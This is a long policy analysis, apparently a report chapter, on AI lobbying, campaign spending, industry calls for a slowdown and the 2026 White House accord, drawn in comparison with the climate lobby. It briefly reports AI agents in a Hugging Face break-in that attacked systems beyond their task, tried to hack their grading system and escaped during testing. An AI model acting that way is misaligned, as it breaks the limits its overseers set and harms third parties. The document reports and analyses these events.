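Tanglis and O'Grady's data can't support their conclusion that the surge in lobbyists "has effectively throttled federal regulation of AI". Congress had not regulated AI before 2023 either, when there were fewer lobbyists. Companies also hire lobbyists when they think a law is coming, so the number would have risen even if the lobbyists achieved nothing. Congress also failed to pass a law overriding state AI rules, which much of the industry wanted and Senator Ted Cruz attempted in 2025. A tendency to pass few laws of any kind would explain both failures.

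### What the climate lobby achieved

Oil, coal, car and manufacturing companies and their trade groups formed the Global Climate Coalition in 1989, and it opposed limits on emissions for more than a decade. In 1995 its scientific advisers wrote in a draft that the basis of the greenhouse effect was "well established", while the coalition was telling the public that the science was unsettled. In 1997 it helped run a $13 million advertising campaign against the Kyoto treaty.

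The advertisements began in September, so they can't have caused the Senate's vote against such a treaty that July, although the coalition had also lobbied senators. There is better evidence of its influence from 2001, when President George W. Bush rejected Kyoto. In State Department notes for a meeting with the coalition that June, officials credited its advice as part of the reason. Officials sometimes flatter visitors, so the notes may overstate the coalition's influence, but they connect its lobbying to a particular decision.

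The sociologist Robert Brulle calculated that US lobbying on climate from 2000 to 2016 came to just over $2 billion, almost 4 percent of all federal lobbying money. Fossil fuel companies, utilities and transport firms outspent environmental groups and renewable energy companies by roughly ten to one. Public Citizen's ratio for AI is lower, between four and five to one, but it counts lobbyists rather than dollars, and its corporate side includes firms that may want quite different things.

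Brulle found that lobbying spending peaked in 2009, when Congress was debating a national cap on emissions, and he concluded that lobbying appears to follow a bill's chances of passing. Total spending therefore can't show how much lobbying changed the outcome. To measure that effect, the economists Kyle Meng and Ashwin Rode used share prices to estimate which companies stood to gain or lose from the 2009 bill, then compared those stakes with what each company spent on lobbying. They estimated that lobbying cut the bill's chance of becoming law from 55 to 42 percent. That is a large effect for one bill, though most of its chance of failure came from other causes. An argument about the effect of AI lobbying needs a similar estimate, and a count of lobbyists isn't enough.

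### New York's RAISE Act

New York has the clearest case of an AI rule that was weakened while the industry was fighting it. In June 2025 the state legislature passed the RAISE Act, which would have barred large developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, a substantive rule much like the ban in SB 1047. In December Governor Kathy Hochul set out to rewrite the bill, and Transformer, a newsletter on AI policy, reported that she was trying to turn it into "an SB 53". The version she agreed with legislators dropped the ban and reduced the maximum fines but kept the duties to publish safety plans and report incidents.

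Industry groups had opposed the bill, so the condition, the behaviour and the weakened rule are all present. It is uncertain how much the opposition mattered, because Hochul had other reasons to copy California, including the convenience of matching rules in the two states. President Trump was also attacking state AI laws that month.

The threat of campaign spending might have been the cause, but the spending itself can't have been, because the largest sums came later. Leading the Future, a political group with more than $100 million, launched in August 2025, while the bill was awaiting the governor's decision. If a politician gives in to such a threat, the group doesn't have to spend its money, so the most effective campaign fund could be one that hardly appears in spending records. This explanation is plausible but nearly impossible to check.

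### The campaign groups

Leading the Future is a network of super PACs, committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. It supports light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws. According to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026), the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz each gave it $25 million. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna were also among its biggest donors. Meta set up separate groups for state elections, including the American Technology Excellence Project and a California committee. Early in 2026, the New York Times reported that Meta had committed $65 million to these groups.

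Leading the Future was modelled on Fairshake, a super PAC that cryptocurrency companies used in 2024. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) describes the method as building a huge fund, punishing candidates who favour regulation and rewarding friendly ones in both parties. One defeat can then influence many legislators who never had the money spent against them.

This time there was an opposing fund, Public First, which launched a few months after Leading the Future and supports tighter rules. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who has also called for slower development, gave it $1 million. Anthropic gave millions more to a nonprofit associated with Public First, on the condition that none of it went to elections. Smaller groups joined in the autumn. Hashim and Irwin (2026), in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*, report $1.65 million in new donations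 to Guardrails Alliance, which campaigned against Leading the Future's candidates, and $4 million in spending by Tomorrow Together.

Together the AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats, a total that leaves out Meta's spending on state races.

### Alex Bores and the New York primary

More than a quarter of that $79 million went to one race, the Democratic primary in New York's 12th District, in Manhattan. According to Stan, Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a co-author of the RAISE Act, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Sledge puts the combined total at $21.3 million. Bores finished second to Micah Lasher in June.

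The candidate Leading the Future opposed lost, but that candidate's side had more money, so it is hard to credit spending with the result. The defeat was perhaps a poor return on the industry's $8 million, because the winner, Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety and has since endorsed "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies.

The defeat could still have frightened legislators elsewhere, but those who studied the race would also have seen that sponsoring an AI law brought Bores about $15 million in support, an amount few state legislators ever attract.

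### The November midterms

The Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins, and most of the Republicans backed by either AI camp lost. The industry spent more on the South Carolina Senate race than on any other competitive seat in the general election. Leading the Future's network spent $4.8 million on the Republican, Darline Graham, by Stan's count. *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) puts the figure at nearly $4.1 million. Graham lost to Annie Andrews, who had called her "Data Center Darline".

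| Race | AI campaign money | Result |
|---|---|---|
| New York 12th District (Democratic primary) | Over $8.1 million against Alex Bores, about $15 million for him | Bores lost to Micah Lasher |
| South Carolina Senate | $4.1 to $4.8 million for Darline Graham (R), from Leading the Future's network | Graham lost |
| Michigan Senate | Just over $1 million for Mike Rogers (R), from the conservative Alliance for a Better Future | Rogers lost |
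| Alabama 2nd District | $960,000 for Rhett Marques (R) in his primary, from Public First | Marques lost in November |
| Maine Senate | $810,000 for Susan Collins (R), from Alliance for a Better Future | Collins lost |
| Colorado 8th District | $600,000 against Gabe Evans (R), from Public First | Evans lost |
| North Carolina 1st District | $509,000 for Laurie Buckhout (R) in her primary, from Leading the Future; $612,000 against her, from Guardrails Alliance | Buckhout lost in November |
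| Nebraska Senate | $263,000 for Pete Ricketts (R) in his primary, from Public First | Ricketts won |

In *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, written for Transformer the morning after the election, Hashim (2026) judged that the industry's groups had failed and that the safety groups had "won big". The first judgment is fair, but the second is generous. The candidate Public First spent the most on had lost in June, and the one it backed in Alabama lost in November. Its success in Colorado came from opposing a Republican in a landslide year for Democrats.

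Party affiliation explains these results better than AI money does. Fewer than 0.5 percent of voters in a New York Times and Siena poll named AI or data centres as their most important issue, according to *Was this the AI election?* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). Hashim thinks that AI decided only some local races and ballot measures, but The Information's *Six Ways the Blue Wave Could Shake Up AI, Crypto and Tech* attributes the Democrats' victories partly to voters' anxiety about AI and technology. Both could be right if worry about AI fed a wider discontent over jobs and living costs, but super PAC advertising would then have had even less to do with the outcome.

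A group's overall win rate is weak evidence that its spending changed election results, because it includes races its candidates were already likely to win. Fairshake boasted that it had backed the winner in 86 of 93 races. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) found that it had won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. Leading the Future also spent mostly on safe seats in the general election. According to Sledge, by late October the AI networks had put only 5 percent of their direct spending into contested general-election races.

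A donation to a candidate in a safe seat can't affect the result, but it may buy gratitude, or at least a meeting. Still, it isn't clear what Leading the Future was buying. It spent $200,000 in support of Representative Nathaniel Moran, an odd choice for a group that set out to discourage regulation, since he co-sponsored the AI Kill Switch Act. Hashim and Irwin report that by October the group had received no new donations for a quarter.

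Its main policy, a federal law overriding the states' AI rules, had also failed to pass Congress. Hashim expected the defeats to make members less afraid of the industry's money. He predicted that early in 2027 Congress would pass a bill requiring the most powerful models to be tested and approved, though the president would still have to sign it. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) says that later in November California officials proposed emergency shutdowns and independent monitors inside AI laboratories, which resemble parts of SB 1047 that SB 53 left out. None of these proposals was law by the end of the month, and amendments could still weaken them, as they weakened SB 53.

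### Counting influence in the news

Lobbying disclosures and campaign filings leave out much of what companies do to shape policy. Birhane et al. (2026) searched news reports for evidence of corporate capture, in which regulators or lawmakers come to serve an industry at the public's expense. They listed 27 patterns, including lobbying, political donations, jobs for former officials, funding of research and disregard for existing laws, and found 249 instances in 100 articles.

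The researchers drew 25 of the 100 articles at random from a collection their own experts had built up, and the other 75 from Reuters coverage around four events: the AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France, and the final negotiations over the European Union's AI Act. The University of Edinburgh's summary, *Study maps how ‘Big AI’ influences AI laws and oversight*, describes all 100 as coverage of those events, which is true only of the Reuters articles.

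Lobbying appears in 40 percent of the articles the experts collected and 3 percent of those from Reuters. Moves between government and industry jobs appear in 24 percent and 5 percent, respectively. The experts had collected articles because they were about influence on regulation, so their collection would be expected to contain more of it. The Reuters sample is the better guide to ordinary news coverage, and 64 of its 75 articles still contain at least one instance of capture.

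That rate is high partly because the list is broad. It covers breaches of copyright and privacy law, exaggerated claims about technology, and officials repeating an industry's arguments. Some of this is misconduct, but an official might repeat an argument because it is correct. Labelling the articles also required judgement. Two people read each article separately. At first they chose exactly the same patterns for 21 of the 100 articles and had no pattern in common for 35, and they settled the differences by discussion.

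The most common argument in the sample, that regulation stifles innovation, appeared in 16 percent of articles. Complaints about red tape came second, at 15 percent. Oil companies made similar arguments about limits on emissions. The similarity shows that people are behaving as they did over climate, but it doesn't show that they got what they wanted.

A sample of news reports can't show how common a tactic is, because journalists can report only what they learn about and editors choose what seems new. More than 3,500 people lobbied on AI in Washington in 2025, yet lobbying appears in only about two of the 75 Reuters articles, because routine pressure isn't news. Birhane et al. found about three patterns per article around the French summit in early 2025, up from about two before, but that rise may mean that reporters had become more interested in the subject. They did not compare rules before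 and after companies applied pressure, and they write that their results do not address correlations with regulatory outcomes or causal effects. To find such effects, someone would have to follow particular clauses through successive drafts of a law and find out who asked for each change.

### Money on both sides

In Brulle's climate figures, opponents of regulation had far more money than its supporters. In the AI campaigns of 2026, the two sides were close enough in money that supporters of regulation outspent the industry in its most important primary. Olson's theory can account for this if some people give for reasons other than their own gain, or if a company expects a rule to hurt its rivals more than itself. Anthropic's critics suspect it of the second motive, but its gifts are consistent with either.

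Brockman withdrew a $25 million donation to Leading the Future after OpenAI staff objected, and Hashim and Irwin report that employees of both OpenAI and Anthropic have given money to the safety side. AI companies compete for a small number of researchers, some of whom fear the technology they are building, so these companies have more reason than oil companies did to worry that staff will leave over a political donation.

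The balance is fragile, though, because much of the money for AI safety comes from Anthropic and from people who became rich in the industry they want to regulate. That side would weaken quickly if Anthropic changed its mind or fell in value. The two sides are also much less evenly matched in lobbying than in elections. Campaign money influences who holds office, while lobbyists work on the wording of bills, and changes to the wording weakened SB 53 and the RAISE Act. The explanation based on concentrated interests therefore carries over better to the drafting of AI laws than to elections, although even for drafting the evidence is mostly timing and what the opponents had asked for.

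### An economy with a stake in AI

Investment in AI is now large enough to affect people who have never worked for an AI company. *The Coming AI Backlash*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, calls AI "the driving force behind the U.S. economy". The Harvard economist Jason Furman calculated that information-processing equipment and software made up about 4 percent of US GDP in the first half of 2025 but accounted for 92 percent of GDP growth. That category includes ordinary computers and office software, so AI's share of GDP was smaller. Furman's figure also overstates how much the investment added to growth, because America imports many of the chips, and imports don't count towards GDP. Even so, a government that slowed this investment would risk slower growth, lower share prices and smaller pension funds.

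This differs from Olson's account, in which a few firms face a public with almost nothing at stake. If much of the country depends on the AI boom, companies don't need to buy influence, because elected officials will protect the boom for their own sakes. But fossil fuel companies had the same advantage. Americans have spent about 5 to 14 percent of GDP on energy since 1970, and a carbon tax would have affected every driver and every household with a heating bill.

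The two industries differ more in who feels the cost. Drivers see the price of petrol every week and blame politicians when it rises. A slowdown in AI would first hurt investors, construction firms and suppliers, while many voters think a new data centre would leave them worse off. In November, despite the large economic stake, voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures. *Will Democrats splinter on AI?* (Irwin, Hashim and Ford, 2026) reports that technology shares then fell on fears that the Democrats' victory would slow construction. Goldman Sachs warned that short-term bans could affect about 45 percent of planned US data centre capacity.

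Fear for the economy may count for more with a president or a Congress facing a recession. But publishing a safety plan or reporting an incident costs very little compared with a data centre, so requiring it would hardly affect investment. Fear for the economy is a much better reason to oppose a construction ban or a limit on training than to oppose the kind of rule California and New York eventually adopted.

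## When AI company leaders asked for a slowdown in September 2026

Oil companies lobbied against limits on emissions, and Exxon also publicly cast doubt on warming projections that its own scientists were getting right, as the California report noted. The accuracy figures come from Geoffrey Supran, Stefan Rahmstorf and Naomi Oreskes, in *Assessing ExxonMobil's Global Warming Projections* (2023). They compared each temperature projection that company scientists made or reported between 1977 and 2003 with the warming that followed. The range of 63 to 83 percent reflects different ways of making that comparison. On average, the scientists projected about 0.2°C of warming per decade, about the same as university and government researchers did.

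Supran and his colleagues also scored the projections on a scale where 100 percent is a perfect forecast and zero is no better than assuming no change in temperature. Exxon's averaged 72 percent, while those Hansen presented to the Senate in 1988 scored between 38 and 66 percent. In 2000 ExxonMobil nevertheless paid for a newspaper advertisement titled "Unsettled Science".

In September 2026, the heads of several leading AI companies said publicly that their technology could soon do catastrophic damage, and they asked for help slowing it down. If denial was the main obstacle to climate policy, and AI policy works the same way, a warning from the industry itself should have brought a binding rule much closer. Instead, the companies got a voluntary accord from Washington that month.

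### From Coxon's resignation to Amodei's essay

On 8 September, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced that he was leaving the AI industry. He had spent three years on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from vast quantities of data. He had worked first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, which he had considered more cautious. The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown* quotes him as saying that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment (trying to make AI systems do what their developers intend), publicly echoed the warning and kept his job.

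Coxon's view was less unusual within the companies than it sounded to outsiders. *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that 1,134 employees of AI laboratories had signed a letter in July asking the US government to build the means to control the pace of development. Amodei was among them. Anthropic had already raised the idea of slowing or suspending development in June, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said in July that developers might need to slow down voluntarily.

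Executives joined the calls for a slowdown on Saturday 12 September, and *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) gives the times. Amodei published "We Must Pace the Frontier" at 10 a.m. Eastern time. An hour later Elon Musk, who had stayed out of earlier calls, wrote "Dario is right". Altman agreed at 12:30 p.m., and in a newly released interview he said that OpenAI would not sell shares to the public that year because it had too much safety work to do. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind was more guarded, writing at 7 p.m. that the direction was correct but "the details need working through". Satya Nadella of Microsoft also agreed.

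### What Amodei asked for

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been improving much faster since about the summer because it was doing more of the work of building its successors (recursive self-improvement). The second was the break-in at Hugging Face in July. OpenAI's agents had attacked targets unrelated to their task and had tried to hack the system that was grading them. Nobody was hurt and the damage was small, but he feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with the same faults could take over the internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

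Amodei proposed three steps. First, each company would give a team of outside evaluators the same continuing access as its employees, so that they could check its safety practices and report incidents. ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026) explains that the evaluators would have offices, badges and company laptops. Amodei cited banking as a precedent, since government supervisors sometimes work inside banks. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the speed of progress. Competitors who agree to hold back a product may be breaking competition law, so Amodei asked Washington for a waiver. Third, the democracies would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian governments, especially China.

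Anthropic committed itself only to the evaluators. They would let outsiders see whether a company was keeping a promise to go slower, but they do not slow anything down themselves. Anthropic made its promise to go slower depend on what its rivals and several governments did.

Amodei also explained why he was asking for a slowdown in 2026, when others had called for a pause in 2023. He argued that the 2023 models were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them, and compared studying them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. With current models, he said, an extra year or two of research could greatly reduce the risk. This argument is reasonable, but it also excuses Anthropic for continuing to build models in the years between.

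Nobody had settled what "slow" meant. Altman said progress would stay rapid but "should be slower than it otherwise could be", because monitoring and safety checks take time and money. A company that agreed to this would be committing to almost nothing that an outsider could measure.

### Huang, Zuckerberg and Trump

Mark Zuckerberg of Meta opposed a coordinated slowdown. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia makes the chips that most of the other companies depend on, opposed it much more loudly. In an interview reported in CBS News' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang calls for AI to be developed*, he said he wanted the industry to go "as fast as we can". He put the risk of AI ending the world by 2030 at zero. Dina (2026), in *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%*, points out that a few weeks earlier he had said laboratories should pace themselves if they felt out of control. Huang also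 called the warnings irresponsible, and Hong (2026), in *‘They must be doing it for ulterior reasons’*, reports that he suspected the people issuing them of having ulterior motives.

Huang gave his reasons at the All-In Summit, a technology conference, and *黄仁勋发声* (龙, 2026) summarises his remarks for Chinese readers. He listed failed predictions, including that AI would replace radiologists within five years and that GPT-2 was too dangerous to release. These are fair criticisms, but a bad forecast about radiologists doesn't help much in judging whether agents that have already broken out of one test environment will do it again with more skill.

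Huang also argued, on engineering grounds, that a company can let its AI improve itself internally as long as it evaluates and tests the product before release. But the agents that attacked Hugging Face escaped during testing, before any release, so this safeguard would come too late to prevent the sort of accident Amodei had described. Huang acknowledged that the safety parts of Amodei's essay deserved to be taken seriously.

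President Trump telephoned Huang during the same conference, and the organisers played the call to the audience. Trump called the scare a hoax and said that data centres would be the oil of the next 20 to 25 years. He had been a little milder on Sunday 13 September, when reporters at his golf course in Ireland asked him about the slowdown. He said that guardrails were possible, but that "negative forces" were "bringing up things that won't happen", and that "whoever wins with AI wins".

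The dates give little support to the idea that the chip industry talked President Trump out of a slowdown. He had already dismissed fears of extinction on Thursday 10 September, two days before Amodei's essay and about a week before Huang's television interview. Huang may well have spoken to him privately before then, but nobody has published a record of such a conversation.

### China, Europe, the markets and the courts

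Berkowitz noted on 13 September that nobody in China was having similar doubts. When President Xi visited Washington later that month, the two governments moved towards a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which is a small part of Amodei's third step. Trump still refused to go much further, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026). The European Commission was more concerned with the escapes than with the slowdown. The Next Web reported in October that the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test their models.

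Investors reacted faster than any government. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* reports that AI shares fell in the first days after the essay. Some shareholders evidently thought a slowdown was possible and would cost them money. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was publicly traded, however, so the fall can't show how investors expected a slowdown to affect those two companies.

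On 18 September, the Associated Press reported, a group of chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for slowing down amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors. Whether or not the suit has merit, it shows that Amodei's request for a waiver addressed a real legal risk, even if it also served as an excuse for inaction. Companies that coordinate a slowdown can expect to defend it in court, but if they wait for permission, people will probably doubt that they meant it.

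### The accord of 29 September

Trump responded to the summer's accidents on 29 September at the White House, where he signed an executive order on terminology that directs federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". He also announced the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which has one page of text and one page of signatures. Amodei, Musk, Huang, Zuckerberg, Sundar Pichai of Google and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, signed it. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

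Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out the four layers of control that the companies accepted:

1. Internal controls that monitor what a model can do and how it behaves, during training and after release, including whether it hacks systems it was never meant to touch.
2. An internal team that checks that those controls work.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator who checks them again.
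4. An independent committee of the company's board that receives the reports and makes sure someone fixes the problems.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. The text creates no legal duty for now, although according to the text it may eventually make sense to turn these measures into law. Trump called it "morally binding". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei called it only "a start", while the president's adviser David Sacks wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

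None of these controls requires anyone to slow down, which is probably why Huang and Zuckerberg could sign. The accord has the same content as a process rule, but nobody can enforce it. California lawmakers had turned a ban into a reporting duty backed by fines, while at the White House a request for limits on speed became internal checks with no fines.

The accord is loose even as a promise. Avani Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that it does not define who counts as an independent assessor or how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai runs Schellman, a firm that sells audits of this kind, so she has an interest in strict standards for auditors, but her complaint is a good one. A developer could hire the firm that helped design its controls, agree on a narrow set of tests, publish a favourable report, and still keep the same promise as a developer that submitted to a searching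 examination. Amodei has described the accord as advocating steps similar to his, but an auditor hired to run such narrow tests would see far less than an evaluator with a desk and a badge.

### What the companies have done since

Anthropic began working with embedded evaluators during the autumn, and OpenAI promised similar access. In a post shortly before Amodei's essay, OpenAI had also asked for mandatory national safety requirements and common measures of progress towards self-improving AI. It kept to its decision to delay selling shares.

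In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a federal law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and a pace for the frontier as a whole. The first three are process rules of the kind California has partly adopted, and the last two are substantive rules. Amodei said Anthropic had taken first steps towards following the framework. He ruled out a halt as "both infeasible and undesirable", but said Anthropic would stop if it came to believe it could not build AI safely.

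In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, found the second essay frustrating because Amodei asserts, with little argument, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. The criticism is fair because Amodei's position depends on that assertion. Continuing to build at a measured speed makes sense if careful work is enough, but someone who doubted that would want the halt that Amodei rejects.

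Meanwhile, the companies continued to pursue growth. On the day of the accord, OpenAI held its annual developer conference and launched products meant to act more independently, including a personal assistant. During Altman's speech, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. OpenAI was also seeking at least $30 billion from private investors, at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. Anthropic's leaked prospectus, the document a company prepares before selling shares, described a path to a valuation of more than $2 trillion.

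The companies may have slowed down without outsiders knowing, since outsiders can't distinguish a company that has held a model back from one whose model isn't ready. But the visible steps were involving evaluators, publishing essays and postponing a share sale, and the companies kept releasing products.

### Why a company would warn about its own product

The simplest explanation is that the executives believed what they said but would have lost too much by acting on it alone. In the Council on Foreign Relations' analysis, Connor Martin describes Anthropic and OpenAI as being in a prisoner's dilemma, in which neither will slow down without assurance that the other won't take advantage. Both were preparing to sell shares, and he cites a projection that spending on AI infrastructure could reach 2.5 percent of American GDP in 2027, so a slowdown would hurt many people besides the two companies.

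Sacrifices are good evidence that people mean what they say, and there have been some. Coxon gave up his job, OpenAI postponed a share sale, and Anthropic let outsiders in without waiting for its rivals. The July letter is also evidence of sincerity, because its signatories worked with the technology and many stood to become rich from it. The report about OpenAI's ignored warnings counts against its executives. Private documents in which company leaders dismissed the danger they were describing in public would be much more damaging, but nobody has produced any.

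Sacks was scornful on the night of the essay, though he later welcomed the accord on 29 September. He dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, and wrote that if they did not, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture", meaning that large companies would use safety rules to shut out competitors. But their refusal wouldn't prove that, because a sincere company in a prisoner's dilemma would also refuse to slow down alone.

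Better evidence would come from the details of the rules the companies ask for. A licence or an audit with a high fixed cost would be hardest on small firms and on developers who give their models away. Desai, who does not oppose audits, warns that an expensive process could shut smaller firms out. Sacks could also point to Amodei's promise in his first essay that coordinated pacing would give companies time "without sacrificing commercial advantage". A slowdown that binds everyone equally tends to keep the leaders in the lead. The other big laboratories agreed so quickly that a plot by Anthropic to beat OpenAI seems less likely. The arrangement could still suit all of them, which is roughly what the subscribers allege in their lawsuit.

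On the other hand, rules that applied only to the largest developers, as most of California's do, would be poorly suited to protecting those developers. The same is true of the embedded evaluators, who put the heaviest burden on the companies that proposed them.

Another suspicion is that the companies issue warnings to protect themselves from lawsuits. Anthropic told investors in its prospectus that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", which makes it harder for shareholders to complain later that the company hid the danger. But any competent lawyer would put such a sentence in a prospectus, whatever the executives believed, so it is weak evidence either way. In lawsuits brought by people other than shareholders, a warning could hurt the company, because the victim of an AI accident could quote Amodei's essay to show that the company had foreseen it.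 The suspicion would deserve more weight if the companies asked for immunity in exchange for following safety rules, but Amodei's five elements do not include immunity.

AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin nonprofit that studies automated decisions, makes a different criticism, that talk of future catastrophe distracts people from harm AI is already doing. *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang dismisses AI fears as 'distraction'* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that Huang also calls fears of extinction a "distraction". But he wants fewer restrictions, while AlgorithmWatch wants more attention to existing abuses.

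The accord lends this criticism some support. It names hacking and biological and chemical threats, but not discrimination, surveillance or lost jobs. Showing that the warnings caused this neglect would require evidence that lawmakers dropped a bill on present harms to work on catastrophic ones, or that companies supported bills on catastrophic harms while lobbying against bills on present ones. The Hugging Face break-in also blurs the distinction, because it was a small present harm and the main evidence offered for worrying about larger ones.

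These explanations can all be partly true of the same person. An executive may fear the technology, want it regulated, and be pleased that the regulation would make things harder for a competitor. For policy, the terms of the rule, which anyone can read, matter more than the motive.

### How far the comparison with Exxon holds

Public denial of the danger does not carry over to the companies that build frontier AI. At Anthropic and OpenAI, employees and chief executives gave broadly the same warning within a week of each other. Denial persists elsewhere in the industry. Huang put the risk at zero, and his company, Nvidia, profits from every new data centre. But there is no sign that Nvidia's engineers privately disagree with him in the way that Exxon's scientists in effect disagreed with their employer.

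The AI companies did resemble Exxon in continuing to build. Exxon kept drilling, and the AI companies kept launching products and raising money, under pressure from investors who sold at the first mention of restraint. A company can admit a danger and still increase it, at least as long as it expects its rivals to continue.

The oil industry eventually reached a similar position. ExxonMobil publicly backed a carbon tax in 2009. In 2021 Greenpeace secretly filmed one of its lobbyists, Keith McCoy, who said that the tax was not going to happen and that supporting it gave the company a talking point. ExxonMobil disowned the remarks. Whether or not he spoke for the company, he described how easy it is to support a rule with no prospect of passing. The AI companies' call for a slowdown in September therefore proves little, and their conduct will be more informative once a bill that would really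 limit the speed of AI development is close to a vote. If they then lobby for exemptions, McCoy's explanation will fit them well.

In September 2026, the AI companies with the most to lose asked for limits, though vaguely, so industry resistance does not explain the delay. The president refused, saying in Ireland that America was ahead of China and he wanted to keep it there.

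## The June 2026 export order and national-security framing

In June 2026, the Trump administration cited national security when it made Anthropic withdraw its two newest models within hours. Three months later, Trump dismissed the calls for a slowdown. If national-security framing explains delay, it should make a government slow to restrain its own AI companies, so the explanation also has to account for the unusual speed of the June order.

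### Energy security in the 1970s and 1980s

In October 1973 Arab oil producers cut off exports to the United States, and for the rest of the decade American presidents treated dependence on foreign oil as a threat to the country. Coal, the most plentiful domestic replacement, releases more carbon dioxide than oil for the same energy. In 1977 President Carter asked for coal output to rise by about two-thirds by 1985, and a 1978 law largely barred new power plants from burning oil or natural gas. On 15 July 1979, eight days before Charney's group met at Woods Hole, Carter proposed a huge programme to replace imported oil, mainly with liquid fuels from coal and shale, which release more carbon dioxide than ordinary petrol.

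Congress funded the programme in the Energy Security Act of 1980, which also commissioned a study of carbon dioxide from the National Academy of Sciences. *Changing Climate* (1983), the resulting study, advised that the evidence then available did not justify turning away from fossil fuels. Cold War rivalry could also count against a cleaner fuel. In 1982 President Reagan used export controls to obstruct a Soviet gas pipeline, partly to keep western Europe from depending on Moscow, and lifted them that November. But worry about oil also led to policies that happened to help the climate. Congress imposed a national speed limit within three months of the embargo and fuel-economy standards for cars in 1975, while France built the nuclear power stations that supplied most of its electricity by the late 1980s. Officials were choosing fuels by where they came from and hardly considered carbon dioxide.

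### The doctrine of AI dominance

According to Lewis Brisbois' *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework for AI Oversight and Cybersecurity* (2026), Trump revoked President Biden's 2023 order on AI on his first day back in office. Biden's order had included a process rule requiring developers of the largest models to report their training runs and safety tests to the government. He based this rule on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets presidents direct industry for national defence. Trump appealed to national strength to remove the rule, as Biden had to create it.

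Three days later Trump made it national policy to sustain and enhance America's "global AI dominance". In May 2025 the Commerce Department announced it would rescind Biden's AI diffusion rule, which had extended export controls to model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. The department said the rule "would have stifled American innovation", as quoted in Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive* (2026).

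The AI Action Plan of July 2025, titled *Winning the Race*, presented dominance in AI as a national-security imperative. It called for fewer regulations, faster construction of data centres and more exports of American AI to allies. Under the plan, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a testing office in the Commerce Department, was also to evaluate frontier models for national-security risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. The doctrine therefore allowed government testing from the start, provided that it did not hold American developers back.

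### The voluntary review

An Anthropic model called Mythos made that condition harder to meet. Anthropic judged Mythos too dangerous to release publicly because of its skill at hacking. *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance* (Cameron, 2026) reports that the model's arrival helped inspire a draft executive order on AI safety. Under the draft, developers would voluntarily show powerful models to the government 90 days before launch. Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, and the conservative activist Amy Kremer were pressing for a mandatory version, according to The Next Web's *Trump to sign an AI oversight order this week*.

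Trump refused to sign the draft on 21 May. THE Journal's *White House Issues New AI Security Framework* (2026), citing the Associated Press, reports that he refused because he feared losing ground to China. He signed a revised order on 2 June. Michigan Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026) reports that the revision cut the review from 90 days to 30.

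This is the closest match to climate in the AI record. Trump worried about a rival, and within two weeks a measure that would have restrained American producers had been weakened. The match is imperfect, partly because the draft was voluntary, so Trump weakened a request rather than a rule. His stated reason for not signing also doesn't explain why officials settled on 30 days, and companies may have lobbied for the shorter period.

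The final text, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), has the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decide which models count as "covered frontier models", using a classified test of their hacking ability. A developer may then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. Officials help to choose those partners. The order states that it does not authorise any mandatory licence, preclearance or permit. Because the threshold depends only on hacking ability, a model that could escape its developer's control or help someone make a pathogen would not be covered on that ground.

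### The letter of 12 June

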